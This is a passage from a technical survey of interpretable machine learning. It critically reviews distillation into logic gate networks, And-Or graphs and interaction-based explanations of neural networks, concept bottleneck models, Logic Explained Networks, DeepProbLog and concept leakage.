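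### Distilling a neural network into logic gates

Frosst and Hinton improved their soft trees by training them on a neural network's predictions, and the same idea applies to logic gates. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, saw it as a way to counter the weakening of the gradient as it passes back through many soft layers. This weakening limits how deep the network can be. The teacher network's probabilities for all the classes give the last layer more information than a label does, so the gradient starts out stronger.

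They first trained ordinary logic networks on 20 data sets, then trained a neural network with hidden layers of 128 units as the teacher for each. The logic network then learned to minimise

$$\alpha T^2\, \text{KL}(p^{t} \,\|\, p^{s}) + (1 - \alpha)\, \text{CE}$$

Here CE is the usual error against the true labels, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities $p^s$ are from the teacher's, $p^t$. A higher temperature *T* makes both sets of probabilities more even, and α sets how much weight the teacher gets. Suh and Jha tried four versions. The first searched for α and *T* together with the network's size and other settings, and the second tested 25 combinations of α and *T* on a fixed design. The third used the teacher only while learning the gates, and the fourth only while learning the wiring.

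Suh and Jha report that distillation matches or improves on the ordinary network on every data set except the one about strokes, and that the largest gain is 15.55 percentage points, on liver disease. These figures are too favourable because they use whichever of the four versions had the highest test accuracy on each data set. The joint search, which Suh and Jha treat as their main method, beat the ordinary network on 10 of the 20 data sets, tied on 2 and lost on 8, with an average gain of only 0.2 points. The liver result also starts from a low baseline of 59.38%, whereas Yue and Jha's ordinary networks averaged 66.5% on that data in 2024.

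A more practical benefit may be faster training. In a single example on a large table of incomes, the usual search for good settings took 13 hours and gave an accuracy of 82.64%, while distillation into a large network with arbitrary settings took 3 hours and gave 82.60%.

The distilled circuit replaces its teacher, so Rudin's objection to surrogate models doesn't apply. Suh and Jha explain one of its decisions about a patient with hepatitis C. The network uses four of the 12 features, and its rules produce eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy". They trace the "disease" votes back to the inputs and give three conditions on liver enzymes in the blood as the explanation: alkaline phosphatase above 40.62 units per litre, aspartate aminotransferase below 55.09 and gamma-glutamyl transferase at most 36.22.

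Each step of the trace is correct, but the conditions are not necessarily a sufficient reason. The decision also depends on whatever limited "healthy" to seven votes. If a different value of the fourth feature could add two more, the network would call some patients healthy even though they met the same three conditions. A program would have to check this. The explanation is still useful, because a doctor can question it. High levels of the last two enzymes are the usual warning signs of liver damage, so a rule that counts low levels towards disease is worth checking.

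### Can anyone read a large circuit?

Supporters of logic gate networks point out that the circuit is an exact description of what the network computes. Each gate has only two inputs, so a reader can trace exactly which earlier gates affected a result, and a person with enough time could in principle understand everything the network does. When researchers reverse-engineer an ordinary neural network, their description usually explains most of its behaviour but not all of it, and it is hard to rule out that something important happens in the unexplained part.

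At one gate per second, a person would need more than 13 hours to work through the small MNIST network for a single image, and 59 days for the largest CIFAR-10 network. Neither is simulatable in Lipton's sense, because working through it takes too long. Sceptics conclude that such a circuit is hardly more readable than a neural network, since people have to find larger units of meaning in both before they can understand anything. The general objection about labels also applies, since only the inputs and outputs have names.

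Random wiring makes these larger units harder to find. A gate in the first layer may combine a pixel at the top left of the image with one at the bottom right only because the program connected them at random. A gate in the fourth layer can depend on 16 such inputs, and a gate in the eighth layer can depend on 256.

The choice of gates also affects how easy a network is to interpret. Petersen and colleagues found that XOR and its opposite, XNOR, were the most common gates in the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 12,000 gates. As with parity, a vote that depends on many XOR gates is likely to have long sufficient reasons, even though each gate is easy to understand.

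For small networks over tabular data, the supporters have the better case, because the inputs have names and the formulas are short. For image networks, exactness is mainly useful to software. A SAT solver can work on the gates directly and may prove that no input produces some forbidden output, though this can take impractically long in the worst case. A person who reads the proof learns that the circuit never produces that output, but not how the circuit works.

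### Models that keep their rules shallow

Some researchers learn rules with only one or two layers of logic instead of deep circuits. These rules can be less compact, since functions such as parity are far longer in DNF than as a deep circuit.

A Tsetlin machine, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, learns many clauses, each of which is an AND of literals. Some clauses vote for a class and others vote against it, and the total determines the prediction. Each clause has a small counter for every literal, which determines whether the clause includes that literal. If the counter runs from 1 to 6, for example, the clause might include the literal only when the counter is at 4 or above. Feedback from each training example moves the counters up or down. If the clause *H* ("income is sufficient") wrongly votes to approve someone with a missed payment, its counter for ¬*M* tends to go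 up, and after enough such cases the clause becomes *H* ∧ ¬*M*. The clauses are Boolean throughout training, so there is no rounding gap. But when a machine has hundreds of overlapping clauses, no single clause explains the decision, which is also a weakness of other voting rule sets.

Truth-table methods keep some of the flexibility of neural networks by limiting how many inputs each unit can see. A unit with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output can compute a complicated weighted sum, but if it has only a few inputs, a program can try all their combinations and write down the answers. For the lender's three variables, a unit might approve an applicant when

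$$H - M + 2G \ge 1$$

Trying all eight input combinations gives five approvals, which simplify to $(H \land \lnot M) \lor G$, the formula from the beginning. This rule matches the unit exactly, so the reader can ignore the weights. But the number of combinations doubles with each added input, so a unit with 20 inputs has more than a million.

The name "neural logic network" covers several designs. In one common kind, each node is an AND or an OR from the start, and training decides which inputs belong to it. An AND node with inputs $x_i$ and membership weights $m_i$ between 0 and 1 computes

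$$\prod_i \big(1 - m_i(1 - x_i)\big)$$

If $m_i$ is 0, the factor is 1 and the input has no effect. If $m_i$ is 1, the factor is $x_i$, as in an ordinary AND. A layer of these nodes followed by an OR is a DNF if the weights end up close enough to 0 or 1 that rounding them is harmless.

Yue and Jha describe another design with the same name. It represents each variable as a vector and each logical operation as a small neural network. Training penalises these networks when they break the laws of logic. A diagram of such a model can look just like a circuit, but the box labelled "AND" contains a learned function that only approximates AND, so its label needs checking like that of any other learned part.

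## And-Or graphs of images and of network outputs

Single pixels make poor inputs for trees and logic gates, partly because one kind of object can look very different from picture to picture. In *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, Zhu and Mumford (2006) proposed breaking a scene into objects, parts, small primitives and finally pixels, much as a grammar breaks a sentence into phrases and words. They represented this image grammar as an And-Or graph. An AND node splits a thing into parts that must all be present, an OR node lists the alternative forms of a thing, and a terminal node is a piece that the grammar doesn't split.

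About fifteen years later, a research group in Shanghai began using And-Or graphs to describe how a trained neural network responds to a single input. These graphs look like the earlier ones, but they serve a different purpose and are much easier to misread.

### A graph that generates 108 clocks

A small grammar for clocks might look like this:

- Clock (AND): hands, numerals and frame
- Hands (OR): a pair or a set of three
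- Pair (AND): hour hand and minute hand
- Set of three (AND): hour hand, minute hand and second hand
- Each hand (OR): plain or arrow-shaped
- Numerals (OR): Arabic, Roman or none
- Frame (OR): round, square or none

To count the possible clocks, multiply at the AND nodes and add at the OR nodes. A pair of hands has 2 × 2 = 4 forms and a set of three has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which makes 12 possible sets of hands. With three options for the numerals and three for the frame, the graph generates 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 clocks from only 12 terminal nodes. A DNF would need a separate term for each clock. (Unlike an OR gate, an OR node here picks exactly one of its branches.)

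The parts of a clock have to be arranged correctly, with the hands meeting in the middle of the frame. Zhu and Mumford's grammar therefore includes relations, which are links between parts. A relation can also rule out combinations. If the hour and minute hands must have the same style, a pair of hands has only 2 forms and a set of three has 4, so the number of possible clocks falls from 108 to 54.

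*Stochastic And-Or Grammars* (2015) describes these graphs as an extension of the grammars that computer scientists use to parse sentences. The smallest pieces don't have to be words, and they can be related in ways other than following one another, so researchers could extend the graphs to events, which consist of actions linked in time or by cause and effect.

### Choosing one reading of a picture

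A program interprets a picture by picking one branch at each OR node it reaches. The chosen nodes and their relations form a parse graph, such as "round frame, Roman numerals, plain hour hand, plain minute hand".

The grammar is stochastic, so each branch has a probability. Suppose 60% of clocks have two hands and 40% have three, and a photograph contains a faint line that might be a second hand. If such a photograph is five times as probable for a three-handed clock as for a two-handed one, the odds in favour of three hands are 0.4 × 5 to 0.6, which is a probability of about 77%. The program would choose the three-hand branch, although two hands are more common.

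In *Bottom-Up/Top-Down Image Parsing with Attribute Grammar*, Han and Zhu (2009) built a parser of this kind for scenes such as buildings, hallways and kitchens. Its only terminal node is a flat rectangle seen in perspective, and it has just six rules for how rectangles can be arranged. It searches for the most probable parse graph given the image. It combines rectangles into larger structures (bottom-up) and uses these structures to predict more rectangles (top-down). For example, it can use three windows in a row to predict where a fourth might be.

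The search is much harder for images than for text. There are 19 places to cut a sentence of 20 words into two phrases, but 524,287 ways to divide 20 image regions into two groups.

### Learning the graph and joining it to a neural network

If people have labelled the parts in the training images, the branch probabilities can come from counts. For example, if 40 of 100 clocks have three hands, the three-hand branch gets a probability of 0.4. Algorithms can also learn the structure of the grammar. One method starts with a trivial grammar and repeatedly adds AND nodes to join parts that often occur together and OR nodes to group parts that can replace each other. It keeps changes that make the grammar more probable given the data. This method did as well as or better than earlier grammar learners on images and events.

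There was limited evidence that such grammars work well on ordinary photographs. *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, which Zhu and Mumford called exploratory, supports the proposal with three case studies. After 2012, neural networks that learned their own visual features took over most of computer vision. A grammar's parse of a picture is easy to follow, but it depends on detectors for the terminal nodes. If the detector for minute hands responds to a scratch on the clock's glass, the parse graph will contain a false label, even if its structure is sensible.

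Some researchers, including Zhu and Quanshi Zhang, later used a trained convolutional network as the detector. In their graphs, a part such as a bird's head is an OR over its possible appearances. Each appearance is an AND of several patterns, and each pattern is an OR over network units that may respond to it in slightly different places. People name the part at the top by labelling a few examples, but they don't name the patterns below it.

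*AOGNets* (2017) instead uses the grammar to determine how the network's parts are connected. Each building block divides the network's internal features into *N* groups and treats them as a "sentence of N words". A sentence of four words has ten phrases: four single words, three pairs, two triples and the whole sentence. The block has an OR node for each phrase. For a phrase of three words, the alternatives are to process it whole, split it after the first word or split it after the second. Each split is an AND node. Further connections link nodes of the same kind whose phrases have the same length.

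Such a block has the structure of an And-Or graph but little of its meaning, because its OR nodes add up the results of all their alternatives instead of choosing one, and its "words" are groups of learned features that nobody has interpreted. Wentworth's objection to suggestive labels applies here too.

### An output as a sum of interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University extracts And-Or graphs from trained networks. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Jie Ren, Mingjie Li and colleagues, 2021) starts with one input, such as a sentence, and treats each word as a variable. It masks a variable by replacing it with a fixed baseline value that is supposed to carry no information. The function *v*(*S*) is the network's output when every variable outside the set *S* is masked. For a classifier, the output is usually the log odds of the correct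 answer, so 0 means a probability of 50% and 2 means about 88%.

The AND interaction of a set *T* is

$$I_{\text{and}}(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

where |*T*| is the number of variables in *T*, also called the interaction's order. This formula, the Harsanyi dividend, comes from game theory. It measures what a group of players achieves beyond the contributions of all its smaller groups.

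For example, suppose a network judges whether the phrase "not bad" is positive:

| Unmasked words | Output *v* | AND interaction of these words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| bad | −3 | −3 |
| not, bad | 2 | 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6 |

Each word lowers the score on its own, but their combination adds 6. The four interactions sum to 0 − 1 − 3 + 6 = 2, the output for the full phrase. For the single word "bad", only the interactions that don't require another word apply, and they sum to 0 − 3 = −3.

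Jie Ren and colleagues turn these numbers into an And-Or graph by making each important interaction an AND node and connecting all the AND nodes to one top node. Two variables that often appear together become a new node that several interactions share, which shortens the graph. They call the top node a "noisy OR", but it adds up the effects of every AND node that is switched on. The OR nodes in the clock grammar choose one branch, so a reader who knows image grammars could easily misunderstand the top node.

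Some outputs are easier to describe with a real OR. In a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", either word may be enough to make the score negative. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, define an OR interaction that takes effect if at least one variable in *T* is unmasked. For a non-empty set *T*, with *N* standing for the set of all variables, it is

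$$I_{\text{or}}(T) = -\sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(N \setminus S)$$

If either word alone lowers the score to −2 and both together also give −2, a single OR interaction of −2 describes the network's response. Describing it with only AND interactions would take three, −2 for each word and +2 for the pair. An OR of ten variables still takes one OR interaction, but would take 1,023 AND interactions.

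### Why the sum always matches

An input with *n* variables has 2<sup>n</sup> masked versions, counting the original. Jie Ren and colleagues prove that the AND interactions reproduce the network's output on all of them:

$$v(L) = \sum_{T \subseteq L} I_{\text{and}}(T) \quad \text{for every set } L$$

We can prove this by replacing each interaction in the sum with its definition and collecting the terms that contain the same *v*(*S*). That output appears once for every set *T* that contains *S* and lies within *L*, with a plus sign if *T* adds an even number of variables to *S* and a minus sign if it adds an odd number. If *S* is smaller than *L*, half of these sets add an even number and half add an odd number, so the terms cancel and only *v*(*L*) is left. The proof for OR interactions is similar.

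The proof doesn't use any property of neural networks and would work equally well for a table of 1,024 random numbers, because it converts 2<sup>n</sup> outputs into 2<sup>n</sup> interactions without losing information. A perfect match is therefore not evidence that the interactions describe how a network works. Jie Ren and colleagues report an average squared error of about 10<sup>−11</sup> for their method on a network trained on census data, compared with 55.6 for Shapley values. But the theorem guarantees zero error, apart from rounding, while Shapley values give only one number per variable and usually can't match the output for every masked version.

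In a more informative experiment, they trained networks to reproduce And-Or functions with known patterns, then compared the strongest interactions with the true patterns. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.97 for one kind of network and 0.98 for another. For a standard interaction measure from game theory, it was 0.87 and 0.90.

### How many interactions a network needs

An explanation with 1,024 terms for ten words is useless to a reader, so the method is worthwhile only if most interactions are close to zero. Researchers call the others salient, and call a network's interactions sparse if few are salient.

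Jie Ren and colleagues found that 10 to 100 interactions were usually enough to approximate the output of networks that classified text, images and tables. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Qihan Ren, Jiayang Gao and colleagues (2023) tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, masking ten words in each. They counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. The averages were between 29 and 51 salient interactions per sentence, out of 1,024 possible, but individual sentences varied a lot. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) reports averages of 21.8 interactions for images of handwritten digits and 45.6 for small colour photographs.

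Zhang, Ren and Lou report the broadest test so far in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (August 2026). They analysed four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes on 100 motorbikes. They masked ten variables for the images and sentences and nine for the motorbikes. Ten variables give 2,048 candidate AND and OR interactions. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and was not noticeably higher for larger ones.

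They also kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input and compared their sum with the network's output on every masked version of that input. The errors amounted to about 0.3% of the variation in the outputs, a close match that the exact theorem does not guarantee.

Using only about ten variables makes the task easier. Zhang, Ren and Lou chose the words and phrases by hand. For images, they divided an early layer of the network, rather than the picture itself, into 25 blocks and masked only the ten most active. The other 15 stayed unchanged in every test, so the explanation doesn't show what they contributed. Including all 25 would have been impractical, because it would have required more than 33 million masked versions of each image.

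Even 50 interactions are a lot to read, especially when some raise the score and others lower it. But a single interaction can help reveal a mistake the network has learned. Jie Ren and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise acceptable English sentences had learned to lower a sentence's score for containing "she was", although nothing is wrong with that phrase.

### Conditions for a proof of sparsity

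Qihan Ren and colleagues prove a limit on the number of salient AND interactions under three conditions:

1. No interaction involves more than *M* variables.
2. On average, the output does not fall as more variables are unmasked.
3. Masking doesn't reduce the output too sharply. If *m* unmasked variables give a certain average output, then a smaller number *m*′ must give at least (*m*′/*m*)<sup>p</sup> times as much.

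In the third condition, outputs are measured relative to the fully masked input. If *p* is 1, inputs with half the variables masked must produce on average at least half the output of the unmasked input, and if *p* is 1.5, at least 35%. In the experiments, *p* was around 0.9 to 1.5. Under these conditions, the number of salient interactions of each order grows roughly like *n*<sup>*p*</sup> instead of exponentially, unless positive and negative interactions almost cancel.

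The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences, depending on the model. The rest had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but these were still sparse. The calculated limits for the three language models were 184 to 293, much higher than the actual counts. The first condition hardly mattered in this test because Qihan Ren and colleagues set *M* to 9, which with ten variables excludes only the interaction among all ten.

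Some functions do not meet the conditions, and the clearest example is the parity of ten variables. If all ten variables are 1 and the masking value is 0, every one of the 1,023 non-empty sets has a non-zero AND interaction. The largest in magnitude is −512, although the output is always 0 or 1. Random noise, periodic functions and ORs of many variables also produce many AND interactions. Qihan Ren and colleagues reply that parity is not a typical classification task and that OR interactions can handle ORs of many variables. Their reply seems fair for photographs, but less so for a language model that has to count or do arithmetic.

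*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* acknowledges that it is hard to check strictly whether a real network meets the conditions. In 2024, sparsity had also not been proved for AND and OR interactions used together. Zhang, Ren and Lou now give a limit for the combination. They require the average output to rise steadily as variables are unmasked, and the size of each step to change only gradually. For example, if the averages for three, four and five unmasked variables are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.55, the steps are 0.10 and 0.15, and the difference of 0.05 must be small enough.

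Their limit is

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

Here *M* is a number calculated from the average outputs, no longer the highest order, and ε is the permitted error. η measures how much of the interactions' total strength remains after positive and negative effects of the same kind and order cancel. If one order has AND interactions of +3, +2 and −4, their sum is 1 and their total strength is 9, so only a ninth remains. The average η was 0.38 for language models and 0.25 for image classifiers, but it was no higher than 0.1 for 13% of the images, and values that low make the limit much weaker.

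The two requirements don't guarantee a large η. Calculating η for a particular input also requires the interactions themselves, so we can't use the formula to show that an explanation will be short before computing it. The theory helps explain why sparsity is common, but it doesn't prove that every well-trained network has it.

### Different functions with the same interactions

Matching all the masked outputs doesn't guarantee that the And-Or graph "encodes the same logic" as the network, although Jie Ren and colleagues argue that it does. For example, suppose one network computes *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, another computes min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), and the input is (1, 1). With a masking value of 0, both networks output 1 if neither variable is masked and 0 otherwise. Both therefore get the same explanation, a single AND interaction of 1.

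Yet the networks compute different functions. At (0.5, 0.5), the first outputs 0.25 and the second outputs 0.5. Even near the original input, raising *x*<sub>1</sub> from 1 to 1.1 increases the first output but not the second. The explanation at (1, 1) does not show this difference, though recalculating the interactions at (0.5, 0.5) would.

The masking value matters too. With 0.5 instead of 0, the same two networks at the same input have these interactions:

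| Masking value | Function | *x*<sub>1</sub> alone | *x*<sub>2</sub> alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first explanation of the product is that the variables matter only together, and the second is that each also matters on its own. Both match every masked output exactly, so the match does not show that either explanation is correct. The match also covers only the masked versions of one input, under one choice of masking value.

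In real applications, there is no obviously correct masking value. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a masked patch with the average colour of all the images and a masked word with a special mask token. For the motorbikes, Zhang, Ren and Lou move the points of a masked part to the centre of the object. Jie Ren and colleagues adjust the masking values slightly to shorten the explanation, and acknowledge that the best choice is an open problem. Of the 1,024 inputs on which a typical explanation matches the network, 1,023 are artificial, and the network may never have been trained on anything like them.

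Verbal descriptions of an interaction need the same caution. Jie Ren and colleagues use the example of "take it easy", whose three words together mean "calm down". A large interaction would show that the words jointly affect the score, but the idea of calming down is a person's interpretation, which the network may not represent.

Zhang, Ren and Lou are more careful than the group was in its early papers. They call the interactions an "analytical lens", accept that other descriptions are possible, and say that theirs is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. They also say that interactions belong to the whole network rather than to particular neurons, unlike the AND and OR gates that other researchers look for among a language model's internal components.

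### Interactions shared by several networks or inputs

Allowing both AND and OR interactions creates another problem, because there are now twice as many interactions as outputs to match, so different explanations can fit the same outputs. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, gives an example of a function that equals either three ANDs and one OR or six ANDs. To choose between such explanations, Li and Zhang split the output into an AND part and an OR part, and search for the split that minimises the total strength of the interactions. This favours short explanations, but it doesn't always lead to the same one.

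Chen and colleagues ran this search twice on the same language model and sentence, with different starting values for the split. They compared the 100 strongest interactions of each type from each run, and only 21% were the same. One of these lists alone is therefore no reason to think that its interactions are the network's real ones. Small errors in the outputs add to the uncertainty. If these are independent, the variance of an AND interaction doubles with every variable it includes, so for ten variables it is 1,024 times the variance of a single output.

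Their remedy is to explain several networks at once and prefer interactions that the networks share. For each set of variables, the search mainly penalises the strongest interaction in any network. If one network has an effect of 3 for "black" and "dog", giving a second network an effect of up to 3 for the same pair adds little to the penalty, whereas using a different pair would add more. Chen and colleagues tested pairs of language models and pairs of image classifiers. The new method found more shared interactions than the old one, and the explanations were still fairly sparse.

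But the networks might share fewer interactions if the search didn't reward sharing. Jie Ren and colleagues had compared networks using AND interactions alone, where no such choice exists. On a scale where 1 means identical, two five-layer networks with the same design but different starting weights had a similarity between 0.25 and 0.38 on three tables of data. The similarity rose to between 0.47 and 0.63 when they trained the networks to resist deliberately misleading inputs. An interaction that several networks share may also describe the task well without describing how any one of them performs it.

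The group's other reply is that the same interactions recur across inputs. Zhang, Ren and Lou divided 50 photographs of people with glasses into nine labelled parts, such as nose and mouth, and collected the 100 interactions that were most often salient. These covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average photograph. The figure for the motorbikes was 68.7%. This is evidence against the worry that every input needs a completely new explanation. However, nine parts form only 36 pairs, so a list of 100 has room for every part and every pair, in both AND and OR form. High coverage is therefore not very surprising if most salient interactions involve only one or two parts.

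Simple interactions also generalize better to new data. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two image classifiers on separate halves of a data set and checked which interactions appeared in both. The two classifiers shared more than 70% of the total effect of single variables, but only about 33% of the effect of interactions among six variables. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Fangbo Li, Junpeng Zhang and colleagues (2026) gradually removed parameters from two image classifiers. The complex interactions disappeared first, with little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially only when the pruning began to destroy interactions of one to three variables.

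These results suggest that interactions measure how far a network's output depends on simple or complicated combinations of inputs. Measuring them could help an engineer detect overfitting, since the complex interactions also grow stronger when a network starts to memorise its training data. The results give weaker support for telling a user that a particular interaction is the reason for a particular decision.

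## Rules over concepts that a network has learned to detect

The And-Or graphs from Shanghai describe a network after training, and people name the interactions later. A designer can instead choose the concepts first and train a network to detect them. Rules can then combine these concepts.

Single pixels are as unsuitable for rules as they are for trees and logic gates. A birdwatcher can easily read the rule "the beak is red and the wings are black", but a program first has to work out from the pixels whether the beak is red. Text has a similar problem, since two customers can make the same complaint without sharing a word. Some language models have a layer of named concepts for this reason.

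A concept bottleneck model, a name that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, splits the task in two:

$$\text{image } x \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \text{concept scores } c \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; \text{answer } y$$

The first part, *g*, is usually a neural network that gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. The second part, *f*, takes only these scores as input. Training *g* properly requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers. CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs, has 11,788 images of 200 species, labelled with 312 yes/no attributes such as whether the wings are blue.

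### From a picture of a seven to a rule for odd numbers

The bottleneck alone doesn't produce a readable rule, because *f* can be another neural network. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed *Logic Explained Networks*, which take named concepts as inputs. Training keeps these networks simple enough for a program to turn their behaviour into formulas. The paper's example, "snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf", would reveal a bias in the training photographs.

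One such network, from Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) in *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, has a special first layer that selects a few concepts for each answer. In one test, it had to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, with the ten digits as concepts. For a picture of a seven, the process might go as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. An image network gives "seven" a score of 0.98 and every other digit a score near 0.
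2. The layer for "odd" rates each concept *j* by adding up the sizes of the weights on its outgoing connections. Call this sum γ<sub>j</sub>, and suppose it is 4 for each odd digit and 1 for each even digit.
3. The layer compares each concept with the most relevant one by computing $e^{(\gamma_j - \gamma_{\max})/\tau}$. At a temperature τ of 1, every odd digit gets 1 and every even digit gets about 0.05.
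4. It multiplies the concept scores by these values, so the even digits almost disappear. The remaining layers then compute the answer, "odd".
5. To extract a rule, a program keeps the concepts whose value in step 3 is at least 0.5 and rounds their scores to 0 or 1. This picture gives one row of a truth table: "seven" is true, "one", "three", "five" and "nine" are false, and the answer is "odd".
6. Other pictures supply more rows. The program turns each row with the answer "odd" into an AND and joins these with OR, starting with the rows that cover the most pictures and stopping when accuracy on separate data no longer improves.

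The resulting DNF has five terms and classifies a number as odd if it is exactly one of the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Of the methods Barbiero and colleagues compared, only theirs recovered the correct rule.

Training encourages short rules by adding a penalty to the usual error:

$$\text{error} + \lambda \sum_i H(\alpha^i), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

For each answer *i*, a softmax calculates each concept's share α<sub>j</sub> of the total relevance. The entropy *H* is zero if one concept has all the relevance and highest if all the shares are equal. Ignoring "seven" would reduce the penalty, but the network would then misclassify sevens.

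Barbiero and colleagues also tested their network on intensive-care records, on data about countries' political systems, and on the CUB birds.

| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of a decision tree | Accuracy of an ordinary neural network | Fidelity of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving intensive care | 79.05% | 77.53% | 77.81% | 79.11% |
| Electoral democracy or not | 94.51% | 85.61% | 94.53% | 90.90% |
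| Odd or even digit | 99.81% | 99.75% | 99.72% | 99.63% |
| Bird species | 92.95% | 81.62% | 93.10% | 99.86% |

Barbiero and colleagues' network was as accurate as an ordinary neural network and clearly more accurate than a decision tree on two tasks. Its rules were almost as accurate as those from trees and Bayesian rule lists, and much shorter. The paper measures a rule's length by the number of terms in its disjunctive normal form (DNF), and takes nine as the most that a lay reader can handle. However, the rules varied between training runs. On a measure of how often the same concepts reappeared over five runs, the digit rules scored 100%, the bird rules 36% and the intensive-care rules 29%.

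The network still makes the decisions, so an extracted rule is a surrogate for *f*, and the intensive-care rules disagree with *f* on about one patient in five. The 99.86% agreement for birds may also overstate how closely the rules match the network if the average treats each species separately. With 200 species, a rule that never applied would agree with a detector for one species on about 99.5% of photographs.

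### What rounding does to a rule

Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025) show in *Categorical Explaining Functors* how the rounding step can make a rule unfaithful. Suppose a network adds two concept scores, *x* and *y*, and answers "yes" if the sum is at least 0.5. Scores of 0.2 and 0.2 give "no", while 0.2 and 0.4 give "yes". All four scores round to 0, so both answers get the same explanation, "neither *x* nor *y*".

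They trained a Logic Explained Network on this function and tested it on 1,000 points, most of them in the region where rounding causes problems. The network was 88.4% accurate, but its rule for "yes" was "*x* or not *x*", which is always true and was right for 75.7% of the points. Adding an input that flags the problem cases changed the rule to "*x* or flagged" and raised its accuracy to 83.8%, but a reader learns from the flag only that the rounded concepts can't explain the case. When the target was the XOR of the rounded inputs, so that rounding lost nothing, the rules were 94.8% accurate and the network was 95.5% accurate.

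### A model that executes its rules

Some models compute their answers by applying the rules directly, so no surrogate is involved. DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, works this way. A programmer supplies the rules, and training adjusts only the network that detects the concepts. DeepProbLog is one of the neuro-symbolic predictors, a family that Marconato, Morettin and colleagues survey in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025, revised August 2026).

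One of their examples is a car that must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. DeepProbLog finds the probability of an answer *y* by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that lead to it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \text{ gives } y} p(c \mid x)$$

If the detector gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats them as independent, the probability of neither is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The car therefore stops with probability 0.92. The scores go into the rule without rounding, and an answer that would break the rule has a probability of exactly zero. The number of combinations to sum over doubles with every yes/no concept, but DeepProbLog can often compile the sum into a much smaller circuit.

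Some related systems use the rules only in training. A method called the semantic loss penalizes a network when its concepts and answers contradict the rules, but the trained network predicts without using them. The rules therefore describe what training encouraged, which may differ from what the network does.

DeepProbLog is exact, but somebody must know the rule in advance. That is easy for arithmetic or traffic law and much harder for telling 200 bird species apart.

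### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept score can be right and still contain more than its name suggests. Suppose two species both have red beaks, and the detector gives "red beak" a score of 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. After rounding, every score is correct. The true value of the concept can't separate the two species, but the score separates them perfectly, and a network that receives it can learn to do so. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives the usual definition in terms of mutual information *I*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

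$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

The predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ contains more information about the answer *Y* than the true concept $C_i$ does. In the example with two equally common species, the predicted concept contains one bit of information about *Y* and the true concept contains none.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict that a person is male. The paper also proposes a test, which sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. It then trains two simple classifiers on the first few concepts, one with the true values and one with the predicted scores. If the predicted scores of irrelevant concepts predict the answer much better than their true values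 do, the scores must contain other information.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) used two leakage scores to compare four designs. One measures the extra information that concepts carry about the answer, and the other measures the extra information they carry about each other. A score of zero means no leakage.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
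|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (a vector for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These figures come from a single training run of each design, so small differences mean little. The energy-based model in the last row has a leakage score near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, which means its concepts don't explain the answer. A leakage score is therefore useful only alongside a check that the answer depends on the concepts.

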